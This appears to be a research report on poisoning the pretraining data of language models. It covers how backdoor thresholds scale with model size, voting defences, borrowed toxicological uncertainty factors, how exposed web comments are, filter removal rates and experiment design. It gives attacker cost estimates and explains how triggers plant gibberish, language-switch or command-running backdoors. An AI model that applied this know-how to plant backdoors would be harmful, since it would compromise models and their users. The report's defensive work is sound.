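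A voting defence shows why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the dataset. A developer could split a million examples into 1,000 equal groups, train a separate model on each, and take the majority answer. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one model, so an attacker needs about 500 of them to change the result. With 100 million examples in groups of the same size, there would be 100,000 models, and the attacker would need about 50,000 poisoned examples.

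Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, a learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m different inputs, and it needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. To corrupt the label of one input, the attacker has to poison about 1/m of the dataset, which is nearly every copy of that input. A larger dataset has more correct copies, so the attacker has to poison more examples.

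Planting a backdoor is a different problem, because the clean data normally contains no correct answers to triggered inputs that the attacker would have to outweigh. Under the conjecture, an attack also succeeds if it reduces the model to guessing, whereas a backdoor has to produce a chosen response. Finally, the conjecture assumes the attacker can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones, but someone posting documents on the web can usually only add them.

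The conjecture is about the best possible defence, and ordinary training can fail at a much lower dose, so it does not contradict the 250-document result. A developer can't treat N/n as a safe dose, because pretraining thousands of separate frontier models and letting them vote would be impractical.

Faster learning helps an attacker in ordinary training because the model needs fewer poisoned examples. But it helps the developer when the model is protected by a voting defence, because the developer can split the data into more groups that are each still large enough to learn from.

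*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns against applying the conjecture to general damage, because the conjecture concerns one chosen input at a time. Poisoned examples that cause a wrong answer on one input may not cause wrong answers on others, so adding up the separate attacks could overestimate what a single set of poisoned examples can do.

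### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder and colleagues measured general damage (worse predictions of clean text) in language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, but their poison was like that used in backdoor research, with a trigger followed by gibberish or a switch to French.

In a smooth model, the damage should be proportional to the square of the poisoned share, ε. Training on clean data brings the model's parameters to a minimum of its error, and a small share of poison moves them a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the error rises with the square of that distance. A poisoned share 100 times smaller would therefore do 10,000 times less damage.

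Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which this argument can't explain. They propose that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. In their simplified regression model, the probability that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^−q, so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner caps extreme values at a level τ. Lowering τ limits the poison's influence but also discards useful information from clean examples.

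The best compromise depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. If data and parameters grow together, each parameter gets only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned example can overwhelm them. The poison affects a fraction of the parameters proportional to ε, and each has a squared error of about τ². Leaving out constants, the total damage is

τ^−q + ε·τ²

The two terms balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

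If clean data per parameter first becomes unlimited, every parameter gets a little poison and a great deal of clean data. The poison then shifts each parameter by about ε·τ, and the damage is

(τ^−(q−1) + ε·τ)²

The best cap now makes the damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The order of the limits matters because one poisoned example can dominate a parameter with little clean data but not one with plenty. With q = 3, an illustrative value, the predictions are:

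| Theory | Exponent | Reduction in damage when the share falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Data and parameters grow together | 0.6 | 16-fold |
| Unlimited data per parameter | 1.33 | 464-fold |
| Smooth model | 2 | 10,000-fold |

The first row resembles Chinchilla-optimal training, and training on more tokens per parameter moves towards the second row. Halder and colleagues use the second case to explain the language-model results, but warn that it may not hold for very small shares. Their explanation also depends on unproven assumptions about how language models train.

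All three versions predict that a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the clean dataset grows. Keeping the damage constant would require poisoning a roughly constant share of the data. The same 250 documents could therefore have almost no effect on a frontier model's ordinary performance and still plant a backdoor.

### Predictions for a model 100 times larger

The table gives the threshold each theory predicts, as a multiple of its value for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The threshold for general damage is the dose that causes a fixed amount of harm, and the lethal dose is the dose that would defeat the best possible defence.

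| Theory | Model and data both grow 100-fold | Only clean data grows 100-fold | Only the model grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact balance, with s = −0.2 and d = +0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Limited capacity, with α = 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.006 |
| Forgetting, with R = 1 trillion tokens | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| Quadratic neuron with the same trigger | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Clean data never opposes the trigger | 1 or less | 1 | 1 or less |
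| Lethal dose | 100 or more | 100 | 1 or more |
| General damage, with q = 3 | about 100 | 100 or more | 1 or less |

The most useful experiment would increase only the clean data, because theories whose predictions match when model and data grow together often differ in this case. Researchers could train a 600-million-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, 100 times its Chinchilla-optimal amount, with several doses from 250 to 25,000 poisoned documents. Each run would take about a fifth of the computing power of one 13-billion-parameter run. If 250 documents still worked, the threshold for that backdoor could not be a constant share of the training data. If the threshold rose to about 600, that would support a real balance between dilution and faster learning.

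Slow forgetting would be harder to detect. If R is a trillion tokens, the threshold in that experiment would rise by only 70%. Training the same small model on 26 trillion tokens would give a much clearer answer, but it would take nearly five times as much computing power as a 13-billion-parameter run.

A companion experiment could train a 13-billion-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, the usual amount for the 600-million-parameter one. If its threshold fell while extra clean data raised the small model's, that would suggest the threshold stays nearly constant only when model size and data grow together. A developer who trained on far more tokens per parameter should then expect a higher threshold. If neither change moved the threshold much, its near-constancy would not depend on scaling the two together. Repeating the runs with a trigger that sometimes appears in clean text would test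 whether clean data fails to dilute the poison because it lacks the trigger. Scoring every model on clean text would measure general damage without any extra training.

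## Turning the estimate into a working limit

Experiment and theory leave a wide range of possible thresholds for a frontier model, but a developer filtering training data has to choose one number. Chemical regulators have the same problem. They usually divide a dose they trust by a round number called an uncertainty factor.

### The factor of 100

In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the safe dose for people at a hundredth of the highest dose with no observed effect in animals. An international committee on food additives adopted their factor a few years later. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) recounts that the number was arbitrary. The factor was meant to cover differences between species, variation among people, illness, poor estimates of how much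 people eat, and additives that make each other more toxic. Toxicologists later reinterpreted it as 10 for animal-to-human differences times 10 for person-to-person differences, and by the early 1980s they had dropped the allowance for mixtures but kept the total at 100.

In 1994 the International Programme on Chemical Safety, which is linked to the World Health Organization, split each factor of 10 further, into two parts. One part covers how the body absorbs and removes a chemical, and the other covers how strongly the tissues react to it. The parts are 4 and 2.5 for differences between animals and humans, and 3.16 each for differences between people. An assessor with data on one part can replace its default value and keep the rest. If measurements show that people and rats clear a chemical equally well, the 4 becomes 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25. Renwick, the toxicologist behind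 the scheme, chose values that multiplied to 100 partly so that it "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

Other gaps in the evidence call for further factors. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, set out EFSA's current rules:

| Gap in the evidence | EFSA's factor |
|---|---|
| Animals instead of people | 10 |
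| Differences between people | 10 |
| A 90-day study instead of a lifetime study | 2 |
| A LOAEL instead of a NOAEL | The spacing between doses in the study |
| Missing studies, or an unusually severe effect | No default; experts decide |

Good data support the factor of 2. In comparisons of short and long animal studies, the longer studies lowered the NOAEL by an average factor of between 1 and 2.6. The LOAEL rule only lowers the estimate to about the next dose down. For the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues, it gives 100, the dose that failed.

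### Reference doses and margins of exposure

Dividing the point of departure by all the relevant factors gives the reference dose, the daily amount that EPA expects people to take in for life without appreciable harm:

reference dose = point of departure / (F₁ × F₂ × …)

With a point of departure of 20 milligrams per kilogram and the usual factor of 100, the reference dose is 0.2.

*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* points out that only two of EPA's five uncertainty factors reduce the projected risk. The other three translate from one dose-response curve to another, such as from rats to people. Projecting a poisoning threshold from a small model to a large one is also a translation, so it doesn't add any safety by itself.

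The margin of exposure is the point of departure divided by the dose people actually receive. The assessor judges whether this ratio is large enough, without declaring any dose safe. EFSA has used this method since 2005 for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. Its point of departure is the BMDL10, the lower limit on the dose that adds a 10% risk, and it considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. If risk falls in a straight line from the BMDL10 to zero, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to an extra risk of one in 100,000.

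The size of the required margin is partly a policy choice. EFSA's *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (2022) uses a margin of 100 for the combined effect of several pesticides because the officials managing the risk had chosen that figure.

### Whether the factors are too cautious

Critics argue that multiplying several cautious factors produces an absurdly cautious result, and arithmetically they are right if each factor really is cautious. Suppose the animal-to-human difference has a median of 3 and is below 10 for 95% of chemicals, and that the same is true of the difference between people. If the two vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, a combined factor of 49 would cover 95% of chemicals. Multiplying the two factors of 10 gives 100, which covers 99%. With four such factors, 900 would be enough to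 cover 95%, but multiplying four factors of 10 gives 10,000.

Martin and colleagues reply that the factors of 10 were never worst-case values. In one comparison of 61 cancer drugs, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose people could tolerate for 37% of the drugs. For rats, the figure was 19%. One estimate is that a factor of 10 for differences between people leaves out 162 healthy adults in a million, while a common proposal for an acceptable risk is 10 in a million. Newborns and people with unusual enzymes can differ from the average by much more.

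Estimates of the share of chemicals for which the full factor of 100 is too small range from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending mostly on the distributions the analyst assumes. Martin and colleagues put it at 15–20% for rat data, using the analysis they consider best founded. The arithmetic above gives a roughly similar share, about 12%, if each factor of 10 covers 80% of chemicals instead of 95%.

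The evidence has weaknesses, since cancer patients are already ill and receive the drugs by injection at nearly toxic doses. Still, it is hard to argue that the factor of 100 is wildly overcautious for chemicals in general. It seems adequate for most and too small for a substantial minority.

The critics' other complaint, that the factors hide a policy choice, is stronger. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, point out that a reference dose doesn't include an estimate of the risk at that dose. If exposure exceeds that dose, the assessor can only say that harm "cannot be excluded", so nobody can compare the cost of reducing exposure with the benefit. People who consider the limits too weak make a similar complaint. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (2023) recommends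 replacing reference doses with doses tied to a stated risk.

### Replacing factors with probabilities

Chiu and Slob developed their method alongside a WHO/IPCS project. The method requires officials to choose openly how large an effect matters, what share of the population may experience it, and how confident they want to be. The analyst then replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution, combines the distributions, and finds the dose that meets all three choices.

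*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) applies the WHO's spreadsheet to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical that damaged the testes of laboratory animals. The target was a dose at which no more than 1% of people would have the effect.

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dose in animals, mg/kg per day | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Adjustment for body size | 8.0 | 15.2 |
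| Other differences between species | 0.33 | 3 |
| Differences between people | 2.2 | 41.9 |

The spreadsheet gives a cautious limit of 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram per day, half the 0.001 that the same paper gets from conventional factors. Dividing the lowest benchmark dose by all three of the highest adjustments would give 0.0001. The spreadsheet's figure is higher because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

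A probabilistic estimate is still uncertain. In Chiu and Slob's examples, the 90% intervals for the final dose span a factor of 40 to 60. The analyst may also need to assume a curve at low doses. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* assumes a straight-line dose response for the solvent PCE because the data on exposed workers were too limited to fit a better curve.

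EPA has not formally adopted the method. EFSA's 2026 guidance recommends investigating it and holding an international review of the factor of 100. EFSA is keeping that factor for now because other countries also use it.

### What a factor for poisoning would have to cover

Hu and colleagues recommend defences against poisoning, but neither they nor *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes a maximum number of poisoned documents or a safety margin for larger models. A developer who wants such a limit has to calculate one, and data exist for only some of the factors needed.

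| What the factor covers | Evidence | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| A model 100 times larger | Pretraining runs at four sizes | 4 |
| A different training recipe | Fine-tuning runs at several learning rates | 4.5, for learning rate alone |
| A more harmful behaviour | A few behaviours, mostly harder to plant than gibberish | 1 |
| Better-designed poison | Comparisons between a few designs | Judgement |

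Suppose the developer starts from 100 documents, the dose at which Souly and colleagues saw no backdoor in their 13-billion-parameter model. Dividing by 4 to account for scale, based on the lowest exponent their results allow (−0.3), gives 25 documents, the bottom of the projected range of 25 to 990. In their fine-tuning runs, a lower learning rate raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. Dividing the 25 documents by this factor leaves 5.6.

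The probabilistic method gives a less severe answer. Suppose the developer's best guess is that neither scale nor recipe changes the threshold, and treats 4 and 4.5 as the 95% limits on how far each could lower it. If the two are independent and log-normal, the combined factor is

exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 4.5)²)) ≈ 7.7

and the limit is about 13 documents.

Both answers are probably too high. Three failed runs at 100 documents don't rule out a large risk at that dose, so a BMDL from a proper series of runs would be a better starting point. The factor for recipe is also based on only one setting in one kind of training. Clarke and colleagues found that adding the right clean data turned a dose with no effect into a working backdoor, and nobody knows how large a factor would cover that. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) explains that when assessors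 are unsure of a distribution's shape, the default factor has to be larger to cover the same share of cases. This applies strongly here because the "distribution" of recipes is a handful of experiments.

The factor for a more harmful behaviour is 1 because a very harmful behaviour can also be hard to plant, as with the command-running backdoor that 250 documents failed to install. It is clearer to account for harm when choosing an acceptable risk than to add a factor whose purpose may be forgotten. A developer might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a gibberish backdoor but only one in 100,000 for a backdoor that runs an attacker's commands. The lower acceptable risk then gives a lower dose on the dose-response curve.

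### The attacker looks for the minimum

No standard factor can cover better-designed poison. A chemical's potency is fixed, but an attacker will choose the most potent poison available. The threshold that matters is therefore

T_min = the smallest T(a) over all feasible attacks a

where T(a) is the threshold for attack a on the developer's model and recipe. If someone shows that an attack works with 250 documents, T_min is at most 250. It could be 200 or 5. A failed attack with 100 documents says nothing about whether a different attack would have succeeded, since potency can vary as widely as it did between Hu and colleagues' two document styles. Confidence limits don't help either, because they describe how precisely an experiment measured its own attack.

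The right factor depends on how hard attackers search. Nobody has measured how thresholds vary across attack designs, but suppose for illustration that they follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 250 documents, where one standard deviation is a factor of 3. The best of 10 designs would typically need about 46 documents, and the best of 1,000 about 7. If defenders have tested 10 designs and attackers 1,000, the defenders need a factor of about 6.5 to cover this difference alone.

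An outside attacker also usually doesn't know the training recipe, can't rehearse on the finished model, and may wait months for the next training run. The smallest dose that an outsider can reliably make work may therefore be well above the smallest dose that could work in principle. However, Hu and colleagues designed their attack without using knowledge of the recipe, and it survived post-training. If thresholds are nearly constant across model sizes, attackers can also learn a lot by practising on small models.

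Even counting the poisoned documents can be difficult. *Winter Soldier* (2026) describes pretraining experiments in which models learned secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data, from optimised poison that made up less than 0.005% of tokens. Searching the data for those responses would have found no poisoned documents.

The developer should record a working limit with its date and the strongest attack it is based on. When someone publishes a stronger attack, the developer has to recalculate the limit, even if the model and its training recipe have not changed.

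### How much poison an outsider could place

A margin of exposure also requires an estimate of the dose that could plausibly occur. In 2023, researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one. The datasets were lists of web addresses, and anyone could buy some of the expired ones. This showed that outsiders could reach training data cheaply, but the attack depended on particular known sources.

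*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how exposed training data is to poisoning through comment sections on ordinary websites. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. They then tracked the simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data, using the public archive Common Crawl and the curation rules for the open model Olmo 3.

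| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives curation | 5.5% |
| **All three** | **0.13%** |

The paper's estimate of 100,000 to a million pages for 250 poisoned documents uses the combined figure, which includes attempts on pages without a comment section. About 4% of pages with a comment section pass the remaining steps, so poisoning 250 such pages would take about 6,300 attempts.

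There is also an error in the other direction. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If total tokens matter most, matching 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 comments in the final data and over 200,000 attempts on pages with comment sections. If the number of training steps containing poison matters more, the lower figure is more accurate. Spam protection would raise both figures, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

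Propaganda campaigns have already put large amounts of unwanted text into the first stage, the web archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that AI training data "has already been compromised", but presence in the archive doesn't prove that any developer trained on the text. DFRLab also could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any content from a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages from 2023. The same model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.

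### How much a filter has to remove

If N poisoned documents reach the collection stage and fewer than L may remain, the filter has to remove a share greater than

1 − L/N

Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach that stage, a quarter of the number of Pravda items in the archive. Leaving fewer than 250 means removing over 97.5% of them, and leaving fewer than 25 means removing over 99.75%.

Ordinary curation already removes some poisoned pages. If it lets through 5.5% of them, 550 of the 10,000 remain for a dedicated filter to handle. The last column of the table shows how many planted test documents the whole process would have to catch, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that it removes enough.

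| Fewer than this many may remain | Total removal | Removal after ordinary curation | Test documents, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 55% | 119 |
| 25 | 99.75% | 95.5% | 1,197 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.8% | about 30,000 |

The first row looks achievable. But ordinary curation isn't designed to detect poison, and pages with natural comments survived curation at a similar rate, 7.2%. An attacker whose documents resemble high-quality text could get much more than 5.5% of them through. The tests also cover only the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant.

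The percentages are averages, so a developer needs a margin for chance. If the filter catches or misses each of the 10,000 poisoned documents independently, it must remove 99.83% of them, leaving 17 on average, to have a 95% chance of leaving fewer than 25. Failures shared across documents are a much greater danger. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter that removes 99.75% on average might catch everything from most attackers and nothing from one in 400. A developer targeted by one of those missed attackers would train on all 10,000 documents, even though the filter met its average target.

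Filters also remove clean text by mistake. DFRLab puts a typical Common Crawl release at about two billion items. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of them discards about 20 million clean pages to catch fewer than 10,000 poisoned ones.

### When a count limit is useless

A developer can design and test a filter against a limit of 250 documents, but not against a limit below one, because nobody can show that a web-scale dataset contains no poison. Applying EFSA's margin of 10,000 to a point of departure of 100 documents would set the limit at an average of 0.01 poisoned documents per training run.

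Count limits also fail when nobody can tell which documents to count. This is often true of general shifts in opinion, because an article written to promote a company can look exactly like one by someone who likes the company. If exposure is uncertain by a factor of 30 or more, refining the threshold from 25 documents to 20 makes little difference to the decision.

In these cases, developers do better to focus on data provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from and who could have changed it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests separating users' comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added text. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments whether the threshold is 25 documents or 2,500. It wouldn't stop a network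 that publishes its own websites, but developers can block known networks by domain. Site owners can also help, and because the publishing software WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in the study, a change to its default settings could reach most of those pages.

Testing the finished model works best for general shifts, because testers don't need to know a trigger. They can ask about many companies or politicians and look for preferences that the model's makers can't explain. Testing is much weaker against backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so ordinary scores didn't reveal the poisoning.

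Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. The agent still has to issue the attacker's command, whatever the trigger is and however many documents planted it. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict it to approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. The developer doesn't need to know the poisoning threshold to use these controls, but they can't stop a backdoor that does harm through what the model writes, such as a subtle flaw in a program that a user later runs.

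## Testing whether the extrapolation holds

A working limit for a frontier model depends on a projection that researchers cannot check directly before using it, but they can test the method behind it. They fit the same rule to their smaller models, predict the threshold of the largest model they can afford to train, and then train that model to check the prediction.

### Predicting a model before training it

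The order of the work matters, because a curve chosen after seeing all the results will nearly always fit them.

1. Write down the unit of dose, the effect and its cutoff, the curves to fit, and the training recipe for every model size.
2. Measure the threshold in the smaller models and fit the power law.
3. Record a predicted threshold for the largest model, with an interval.
4. Train the largest model at several doses and score the prediction.

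In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly tested ordinary scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error at predicting text) from its size and the amount of training data. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. Poisoning researchers could do the same, using a middle-sized model to choose between curves and saving the largest for a single final test. If the prediction fails, they can refit the curve to all the models, but the new curve then needs a new test.

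Researchers will run only a few tests on the largest model. Suppose it is 22 times the size of the smallest model, whose threshold they know well. They predict that the threshold will not change with size (a scale exponent, b, of 0), and they train four large models at each of three doses. If the dose-response curve is as steep as the Hill curve in the invented benchmark-dose example, the chance of installation at each dose is as follows:

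| True b | Half the predicted threshold | Predicted threshold | Double | Installations expected in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 27% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 5% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Twelve runs would easily be enough to detect a threshold that is really a constant share of the data, and would usually be enough to detect a b of 0.3. They would not be enough to reliably distinguish a b of 0.1 from a b of 0.

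Researchers can score the prediction by reporting the ratio of the measured threshold to the predicted one, and whether the measured threshold fell inside the predicted interval. The direction of a miss also matters, because if the measured threshold fell below the interval, a developer relying on the projection would have allowed too much poison. If the fitted exponent predicts no better than assuming the threshold stays the same, there is little reason to use it.

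One successful prediction is weak evidence that the method is reliable. Even if ten intervals for ten different backdoors all contained the measured threshold, the true hit rate could be as low as 74%. In the cancer-drug comparison that Martin and colleagues cite, dividing the mouse dose by ten was enough for only 63% of the drugs. A test of that rule on three of the drugs would still have had a one-in-four chance of succeeding on all three.

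The held-out model also has to be much larger than the others. Suppose the threshold follows the earlier illustrative formula, T = 120 + 2 · (N/600 million). A power law fitted to the models with 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters would predict a threshold of 147 documents at 13 billion parameters, where the true value would be 163. That is close enough to pass almost any test. At 1.3 trillion parameters, however, the same power law gives about 200 documents and the formula about 4,450. Holding out a 70-billion-parameter model would make the error easier to detect, because the power law would predict 165 documents and the true threshold would be 353. This error would only make a developer too strict, but an error in the other direction would make the developer too lenient and could be just as hard to detect.

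### The precision needed

Suppose researchers want to tell b = 0 from b = 0.1 using two models, one 20 times the size of the other. The difference amounts to a 35% rise in the threshold. If σ is the standard error of each threshold, as a fraction of its value, the standard error of b is

√2 · σ / ln 20

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, 0.1 has to be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

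σ = 0.1 · ln 20 / (2.8 · √2) ≈ 0.076

so the researchers need to know each threshold to within a standard error of about 8%.

The hypothetical series of 40 poisoned runs gives a standard error of about 17% for the dose that installs the backdoor half the time. With 40 runs at each model size, the smallest reliably detectable b is about 0.22. Cutting the standard error to 8% would take nearly 200 runs at each size. If the dose-response curve were twice as steep, about a quarter as many runs would give the same precision, provided the doses still covered the range where the curve rises.

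Published pretraining studies use far fewer seeds. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained at most three models per set-up. Three seeds are too few even with a continuous measure, such as the number of poisoned documents a model has seen when it starts producing gibberish. If that number had a standard deviation of 20% across seeds, three seeds would give a standard error of about 12%, and it would take seven seeds to reduce the standard error to about 8%.

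If all four model sizes in the 250-document study were measured equally well, including the two middle models would reduce the standard error of b by only 8% compared with using the smallest and largest alone. The middle models are still worth training, because two sizes can't show whether the trend bends.

Poor tuning could distort b by more than any of these errors. In the 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, small models were much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings per size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. In fine-tuning, the learning rate changed a poisoning threshold by a factor of 4.5. A change that large at one end of a 20-fold range of model sizes would shift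 b by 0.5.

### What the test costs

Because training data grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed for training rises with its square. Training a model with 100 times the parameters and data of the 13-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 times its 2 × 10^22 operations, or 2 × 10^26. That is about 20 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Measuring a threshold precisely takes far less computing power in a small model than in a large one. Two hundred runs of the 600-million-parameter model would take less than half the computing power of a single 13-billion-parameter run. Two hundred runs of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 40% as much as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Measuring the small model's threshold almost exactly therefore makes sense, and it reduces the number of large runs needed from about 200 to about 100. That is still too many for most research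 groups, so a realistic test can rule out large values of b but not small ones.

Researchers can also fit several experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data in total. One experiment reproduced a backdoor from Zhang and colleagues that makes a model repeat its prompt. The trained model answered 55.2% of separate benchmark questions correctly, against 55.5% for a comparable model trained without the experiments. To check for interference, the researchers briefly trained copies of a saved model on each experiment's data and found no significant effects on the other experiments.

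A poisoning study could use this approach to test 20 backdoors in every run, each with its own trigger and dose. Ten runs would then produce 200 results, but backdoors in the same run share a seed and a recipe. If their results had a correlation of 0.1, the 200 would carry as much information as about 69 independent results. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours, as these backdoors would. A model that has learned one trigger might learn the next more easily.

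### Cheaper substitutes

Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia models from saved checkpoints, restoring the training algorithm's internal state as well as the model's parameters. Their 300-step runs covered only about 630 million tokens. In the full 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, the poison appeared about once every billion tokens. Adding 50 documents at that spacing would take about 50 billion tokens, a fifth of the full run. Shorter tests have to place poisoned documents closer together, so they can't measure whether a model forgets the poison over the long gaps between exposures.

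Researchers can test models of frontier size by continuing to train a large open-weight model. Training a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on another 10 billion tokens would take about a seventh of the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch. However, this method tests only poison added after the original training. The developer may not have released the original data or the optimizer state, and the researchers have to choose a new learning rate. Late poison worked well in some fine-tuning runs and failed in others, so a threshold measured this way could be too high or too low.

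Researchers can measure a dose-response curve within one run by testing the model repeatedly as it sees more poison. In the 250-document study, the link between poisoned documents seen and attack success became more consistent as models grew, which is encouraging for this method. But every point comes from the same seed, so one run can't give a probability of installation. The learning rate also changes during the run, and a measurement taken before post-training may be a poor predictor of the finished model's behavior.

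**Fine-tuning instead of pretraining.** The two language-switching experiments by Souly and colleagues show how much fine-tuning and pretraining can differ. GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on one example per step, so its 50 to 90 poisoned examples were spread over as many steps. Pythia, resumed from pretraining checkpoints, needed around 50 times as many poisoned examples but less than a tenth as many poisoned steps. Fine-tuning experiments can suggest which factors matter, but they can't show how many poisoned examples an attack on pretraining would need.

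Any substitute for full pretraining needs to be checked against it. Researchers can run both at two or more small model sizes, then use the substitute for larger models only if it gives the same thresholds and the same trend across sizes.

### How often extrapolated trends hold

Scaling laws have a reasonable record of predicting loss a short distance beyond the data. In the 2026 experiments, they extrapolated well across about a tenfold range of model sizes, but small sampling errors grew beyond that range. Separate fits, each based on 128 runs, agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the loss that models would eventually approach.

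Performance on specific tasks is harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the other tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The 39% figure measures how many tasks had a regular trend, not how many forecasts were correct, but it makes an untested trend a poor basis for a safety limit.

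Two studies also found different trends on the same test of common sense, even though both had trained models on the same body of text. Performance rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. The researchers add that better methods may make such trends more reliable.

The backdoor results of Hughes and colleagues are a similar reason for caution. They installed a backdoor that makes answers negative in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, but failed to install it in models with 7 and 70 billion. Extrapolating from the four successes would have led to a wrong prediction for the largest model. The models came from different families, so size may not be the cause, but a frontier model will also differ from the test models in more than size.

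### From a small test to a large deployment

A related kind of forecast estimates how a finished model will behave when it receives far more prompts than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, p, that each test prompt would produce a harmful response. This probability can be above zero even if the prompt has never produced one. They then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of how rare a prompt that risky was.

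On that line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 2 in a billion for the riskiest prompt in 100 and about 5 in 100,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p has halved from 20 to 10, and the forecast for p is 0.7% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 8% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with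 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution.

They also forecast the share of prompts that would exceed a chosen probability when too few had done so in the test to measure that share. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6 or 7.

This method could help estimate how often a known backdoor with a very low attack success rate (ASR) would work across many triggered prompts. It can't find an unknown backdoor, because the test prompts must resemble the real ones, and a test set without the trigger doesn't show how the model responds to triggered prompts. It also doesn't show how the poisoning threshold changes with model size.

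### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moves with the learning rate | In fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, it rose from 20 to 90 examples as the rate fell | Tune every size separately, repeat the smallest at two or more rates, and widen the interval to cover the difference |
| Seeds disagree | Four *SilentCall* runs had final losses within 0.007 of each other but ASRs from 23% to 99.7% | Treat the dose as close to the threshold, add runs there, and report the share that installed the backdoor |
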